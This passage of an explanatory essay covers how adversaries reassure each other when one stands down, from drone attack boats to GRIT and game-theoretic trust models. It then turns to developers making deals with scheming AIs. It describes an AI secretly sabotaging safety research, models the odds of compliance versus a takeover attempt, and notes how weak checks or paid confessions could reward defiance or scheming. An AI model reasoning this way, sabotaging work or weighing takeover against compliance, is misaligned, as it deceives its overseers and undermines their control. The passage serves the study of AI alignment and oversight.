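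Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that a state could act alone by declaring that its autonomous vehicles will fire only if fired upon. If every state did this, no machine would shoot first. But nobody could confirm in advance that a state's vehicles would behave as declared. The later CNAS report lists a vehicle's emergency rules of engagement, whether it is autonomous, and who owns it among the things that other states cannot readily verify. They can more easily verify its position, movements and markings, and sometimes its weapons. Even an honest declaration might fail if a machine mistook something harmless for an attack, as the Patriot did.

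The strongest objection is that similar rules have failed in the past. Before the First World War, the law set rules for how warships could stop merchant ships. Submarines could not follow them without surfacing, which put them in danger, and the rules collapsed. Horowitz and Scharre accept that rules for autonomous vehicles could fail in the same way if breaking them brought a large enough advantage. An attacker gains that kind of advantage by pretending that its boats have stood down.

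Progress has been slow. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the charity Founders Pledge, describes a workshop that followed the charity's $100,000 grant to explore the idea. One participant thought the experts had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone before them combined. In November 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels for deconfliction. The International Maritime Organization has moved the expected date of its voluntary rules for autonomous ships from 2025 to 2026, and that of its binding rules from 2028 to 2032. The rules are for cargo ships, not armed boats.

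### When the radio link fails

An uncrewed vehicle needs instructions for what to do if it loses contact with its operator. Many drones circle for a while to try to regain the link and then fly home. In the United States, a drone that has lost its link can send transponder code 7400 to warn air traffic controllers.

The instructions a drone follows when it loses its control link can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link near Washington and, because of a software fault, did not turn back as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace before its operators regained control.

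The boats' designer has to choose whether a boat that loses contact should stop, go home or carry on. Carrying on is tempting for an attack boat, because a jammer could defeat the attack if the boat stopped or went home, just as it could if the boat operated under a lease. The American bomber force partly solved this problem in the 1950s. Its bombers flew to a set point and turned back unless they received an order to continue, so a broken radio cancelled the attack. The boats could wait for a similar order at a line beyond the reach of the harbour's jammers. This would reassure the harbour about any boat that had not yet crossed the line, but it would not have helped with the sixth boat, which was well past any such line when the operator changed its mind.

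The CNAS report recommends that states agree on ways to show that an uncrewed vehicle is out of control. Under the international collision rules, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre already shows two black balls by day or two red lights at night. The drifting boat could switch on the red lights automatically when its engine failed. They would help explain why it had not turned away, but would not show whether its charge was live.

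The same report suggests that states avoid blinding uncrewed vehicles' sensors or disrupting their communications. This is sensible in peacetime, but no one defending a harbour under attack would accept it in full.

### Five minutes at the harbour

A hotline would be almost useless against the sixth boat, which will arrive in just over five minutes. The officers in Syria took 27 minutes to pass on one message. The two sides would have to agree in advance what each signal means and how the guns will respond to it.

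As a first step, a harbour whose jamming blocks the recall of attacking boats could leave one announced frequency clear for two seconds in every thirty. That is long enough for a short signed recall but too short to steer a boat by live video. A boat at 35 knots covers about 540 metres in each thirty-second cycle. An attacker could also use the gaps, perhaps to send its boats a new target, so the harbour would be accepting some risk in return for the chance that a genuine recall gets through.

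The harbour's defenders could then announce that they will fire on any boat within one nautical mile that is still approaching at more than 10 knots. The sixth boat would reach the one-mile line about three minutes and 25 seconds after the recall, which allows at least six attempts to get the message through. If it kept coming, the defenders would have about 100 seconds to stop it. A boat pretending to have stood down could cross the line at nine knots, then speed up and cover the last half mile in 51 seconds, so the defenders would need a second line that no boat under power may cross at any speed.

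The defenders should judge the boats by radar and verify the positions that the boats broadcast. Ships report their positions through the automatic identification system, which has no built-in protection against forgery. Anthony and colleagues report that in June 2021, false signals showed a British and a Dutch warship heading for the Russian-occupied naval base at Sevastopol while both were elsewhere.

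A hotline would be much more useful for the drifting boat. If the boat broke down three miles out and the tide carries it at two knots, it will take an hour and a half to arrive. In that time, harbour staff can telephone the operator, ask whether the charge is live and how to make it safe, and send a tug or sink the boat if they don't believe the answer.

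## Terms for the party that stands down

If an operator tells an enemy harbour how to make its drifting boat safe, the harbour also learns how to disarm the rest of the operator's fleet. It could do so and then send its navy to the operator's port. A sender that gives up its means of attack therefore has to trust the receiver not to exploit this, and the receiver's promises are no easier to believe than the sender's.

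### Each side waits for the other

Suppose that both sides sincerely want to stop. They may still fail, for the following reasons:

1. The harbour will relax only when the boats can no longer attack.
2. To convince it, the operator has to disarm them.
3. The same boats deter the harbour's navy from attacking the operator's port.
4. Once the boats are harmless, the navy might gain by attacking, and nobody would punish it.
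5. The operator foresees this, so it keeps the boats armed until the navy withdraws.
6. The harbour needs its navy in case the stand-down is fake, so it keeps the navy in place until the operator disarms the boats.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) describes the nuclear arms race as a "waiting game" in which each party does nothing while pressing the other for concessions.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. A harbour that only wants its ships left alone may have no use for the operator's port. The danger is greater when the concession is useful to the receiver. If the trading firm gives its rival a list of the accounts the firm opened under false names, the rival can close them all, but it can also use the list as evidence in court.

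Exchanging concessions in stages limits what either side can lose. If the operator disarms one boat each time the navy withdraws one ship, a side that cheats gains an advantage of only one boat or one ship. Whoever receives the last concession can still give nothing in return, so that concession should be small.

### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for starting such an exchange, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement, then takes bigger ones if the other side reciprocates.

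*Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) gives ten rules. The side that starts should announce each step in advance and carry it out on schedule, whatever the other side has promised. It should invite a response without specifying its exact form, because a demand implies a threat. If the other side does not respond, the side that started should keep taking steps of about the same risk for a considerable time. The steps should be easy to verify and should vary in kind and place, so that they do not keep weakening the same defence.

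GRIT's rules also require each side to keep its ability to retaliate, which limits how much either side can give up. The operator could give up its attack boats under these rules only if it had another way to defend its port.

Osgood's main example is from 1963, when President Kennedy announced on 10 June that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as no other country did so. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of Kennedy's speech, and a treaty against atmospheric tests followed. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that both sides reduced their defence budgets and troops in central Europe.

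The exchange stalled that autumn. Clinton St. Quarterly, drawing on the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, reports that West Germany objected and that an American election was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to propose steps, which the United States had to match if it wanted to preserve the new mood. Neither side had given up anything that closed off its future options, so we can learn little from the episode about a sender that has to give up its means for good.

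It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of the book, sent from Michigan. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT.

### How large the first step should be

A first step has to be small enough for an honest side to risk and large enough that a dishonest side would not take it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used game theory to determine when such a step exists. He concluded that trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy sides are.

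Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model with these payoffs:

| Outcome | A trustworthy side earns | An untrustworthy side earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other side's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other side exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

The two sides play twice. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by α, so α measures the size of the first step. Each side knows its own type and believes with probability p that the other is trustworthy.

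Cooperating in the first round proves that a side is trustworthy if two conditions hold:

- **An untrustworthy side would rather exploit the other at once.** This earns it 2αp on average. If it cooperates first and betrays the other side in the second round, it earns α(2p − 1) + 2p. Exploiting at once is better if α is greater than 2p.
- **A trustworthy side is willing to take the risk.** Cooperating earns it α(3p − 1) + 2p, and holding back earns it αp. Cooperating is better if α(1 − 2p) is less than 2p.

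When p is below one half, both conditions hold if

2p < α < 2p / (1 − 2p).

With p at one third, the first round can be worth between about 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. This range shrinks quickly as trust falls. The ratio α has to be between 0.2 and 0.25 when p is 0.1, and between 0.02 and 0.0204 when p is 0.01. Kydd argued in a 2005 book that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other, and the formula supports this. But two very suspicious sides would have to judge the value of a concession to within about 2%, which is hardly possible in a real conflict.

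Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for money. As the model predicted, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less than the model predicted. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, 60 to 80% of trustworthy pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes.

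The concessions were also only moderately good evidence that a player was trustworthy. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the first-round concessions when α was 0.2, and nearly 85% when α was 2. If about half of all the players were trustworthy, the likelihood ratios were at most 1.5 and about 5.7. The harbour in the first section needed a ratio of 99, so it would need several such concessions or other evidence.

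### Lifting countermeasures one at a time

Bidgood cites the scholar Wheeler's objection that GRIT does not ensure that a side which has been trustworthy will remain so when the stakes are higher. A receiver can partly meet this objection by requiring new evidence before it lifts each countermeasure.

Suppose the rival has three countermeasures against the trading firm, each with its own threshold, and initially gives even odds that the stand-down is real. The figures are invented.

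| What the rival learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | What the rival then lifts | Odds it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's list of its accounts matches the rival's own records | 5 | 5 to 1 | The block on the firm's ordinary customer account | 4 to 1 |
| The firm's outside providers certify that they have fenced off the copying jobs | 4 | 20 to 1 | The automatic closing of suspicious new accounts | 19 to 1 |
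| No copying occurs for 30 days after that | 6.4 | 128 to 1 | The limit on how many prices the firm can read | 99 to 1 |

The last ratio is based on an assumed probability of 0.06 a day that a pretender would resume once the rival had lifted the first two countermeasures. If the rival had insisted on 99 to 1 before lifting any, the ratio would have stayed at about 20 to 1, and the two firms would still be waiting for each other.

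A pretender with a hidden provider could pass the first two checks. If 10% of pretenders have one, the combined ratio for those checks cannot exceed 10. The rival should therefore keep closing suspicious accounts until it has another kind of evidence, such as quiet days after it lifts the first countermeasure.

The exchange also favors the rival, because the firm can never take back its list but the rival can restore a block within minutes. The firm should ask for something equally permanent in return, such as a signed agreement not to sue over the past copying. Alternatively, a neutral lawyer could compare the list with the rival's records and report only whether they match.

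### An AI with goals of its own

An AI system might have goals that its developer never intended. If such a system stood down, it would be the sender and the developer would be the receiver.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, considers how a developer might negotiate with one. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developer's aims while working toward its own. The one they imagine quietly sabotages safety research but is too weak to seize power. Its developer will soon replace it with a stronger model, which may have different goals, so the schemer has little to gain by waiting. The proposed deal works roughly like this:

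1. The developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI is not a legal person, so it cannot rely on the courts to enforce a contract itself.
2. The AI stops its sabotage, demonstrates how it could deceive its developer and reveals any security flaws it knows about.
3. The developer trains the AI on documents about the deal, so that the AI will know about it in other conversations.
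4. The foundation keeps most of the money in escrow until people have better tools for finding out whether the AI kept its word.
5. If it did, the AI can spend the money on anything harmless.

The AI takes a much greater risk than the developer in this exchange. Redwood Research points out that the developer may learn the AI's secrets during the negotiation, whereas the AI will by default forget that the negotiation took place. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), warns that even a deal that goes roughly to plan could be bad for the AI. The developer may modify the AI or keep it out of use once it has admitted to scheming.

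### How believable the promise has to be

A simple model can show when such an AI would do better to comply. Suppose it has a single goal, which people promise to fulfil later if it behaves. Let t be the credibility of that promise, meaning the probability the AI gives to people trying to keep it if they are still in control and judge that the AI has complied. Let h be the chance that they succeed, and f the chance that they wrongly judge a compliant AI to have cheated. If the AI complies, it achieves its goal with probability

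t × h × (1 − f).

If it defies them, it takes power with probability τ and then achieves its goal with probability m. If the attempt fails, it still receives the reward unless people detect the defiance, which they do with probability d. Defiance therefore achieves the goal with probability

τ × m + (1 − τ) × t × h × (1 − d).

If h is 0.9, f is 0.1, m is 0.8 and d is 0.7, an AI with a 1% chance of taking power does better by complying when t is above about 0.015. The threshold rises to 0.59 for an AI with a 50% chance and 0.92 for one with a 90% chance. So when an AI's chance is very low, even a promise it strongly doubts may be enough. This is why Redwood Research concentrates on "early" AIs, which have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

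A credible promise of a reward can also backfire if the checks are poor. Suppose people wrongly reject 40% of compliant AIs and catch only 20% of defiant ones. A weak AI that attempts a takeover is then more likely to receive the reward than one that complies, so a more credible promise makes defiance more attractive.

The AI might also keep its word for reasons unrelated to the reward, for example because it learned from human writing that people should keep their promises. The model adds this as a separate term:

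log-odds of complying = Λ(t) + β × (chance of success by complying − chance of success by defying).

Here Λ(t) is the AI's inclination to comply regardless of success, and β is how strongly it pursues its goal. Researchers would have to measure how Λ changes with t, because theory alone cannot determine it. The model also treats the goal as all or nothing and leaves out impatience, which matters because an AI that wanted its reward soon would gain little from money in escrow.

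### A policy on lying to AI

AIs have good reason to doubt such promises, because developers routinely put them in made-up situations to see how they behave. Lukas Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, suggests that developers adopt a policy on when to be honest with AIs and never deceive them about deals. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out such a policy in detail for an imaginary company.

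The company would reserve a pair of markers, called honesty tags, and promise not to lie intentionally in any text between them. Only designated staff could use the tags, and filters would remove them from anything users typed. The company would train its models to recognise the tags, and a compliance officer would publish a report every quarter.

There are two exceptions. Internet text that the company trains on may contain the tags alongside false statements. The company may also test a model with false tagged statements if the model has to withstand any possible input and the filters cannot remove the tags. It would then have to train that model not to trust the tags.

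Some models will not know about the policy, perhaps because researchers have led them to believe that another company made them. The draft forbids making false offers of cooperation to these models, even untagged ones, except in some of the same robustness tests. The company would also save the weights of every model it had deployed, so that it could later compensate a model harmed by a deception.

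The policy would make some safety tests harder. For example, a researcher cannot easily test how a model behaves under a reckless developer while reminding it that its real developer has promised to be honest. Forethought acknowledges this conflict and leaves several questions open, including whether developers may implant beliefs in a model by altering its internal activity.

### Doubts about the deals

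A developer that can deceive a model about everything else could also invent the honesty policy. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* replies that an AI able to do advanced AI research would have to know a lot about how developers deceive models. It could then judge whether faking the evidence for a deal would take more resources than honouring the deal. If the AI could not detect the deception at all, nothing it did would help, so it might as well act as if the world were real.

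This reply is more convincing for future systems than for current ones. Even according to the same analysis, no current AI has a source of information that its developer cannot manipulate. Developers can already implant plausible false beliefs by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents. Restricting research into such methods might make deals more believable, but would take away tools that safety testers use.

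An AI that trusts today's managers may still doubt their successors. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the company's safety policy as "designed to evolve", and Anthropic changed it in February 2026. A company may have good reasons to revise a policy, but an AI waiting decades for its reward needs a firmer promise. Forethought suggests a company could sign a contract to pay penalties if it broke its honesty policy. The foundation would help too, because the AI would mainly have to trust its trustees rather than the company.

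The quickest remedy is to pay at once and irrevocably, which *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours. But then the developer has to pay before it can check the work, whose quality may take years to judge. The two sides could proceed in stages, as the trading firm and its rival did. The developer could pay immediately for evidence that it can check immediately, and put payment for the rest in escrow. Honouring small deals would also give later AIs some reason to trust the developer.

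Payment might encourage the behaviour it is meant to end. Transformer points out that if a developer offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Redwood Research suggests paying only AIs that are actually scheming and can help, which would exclude false confessions but strengthen this incentive. A developer could reduce the incentive by paying just as much to AIs that had never schemed, as long as they cooperated with the same checks, though this would cost more.

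An AI's acceptance of a deal is hard to interpret. Redwood Research warns that an AI with nothing to confess might accept for no particular reason. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let an older model, Claude 3 Opus, object to tasks instead of deceiving the researchers. They offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model took the offer more than 75% of the time, and they donated the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish.

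Proposals for deals with misaligned AIs usually treat the AI's motives as less important than whether its behaviour changes. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* proposes telling honest AIs to negotiate as if they were schemers, so that a real schemer would not expose itself just by discussing terms. The developer then could not tell from the negotiation whether the AI was a schemer, and would have to rely on what the AI handed over. If the AI points to a line of code that it sabotaged, the developer can examine that line whether or not the AI wanted payment.
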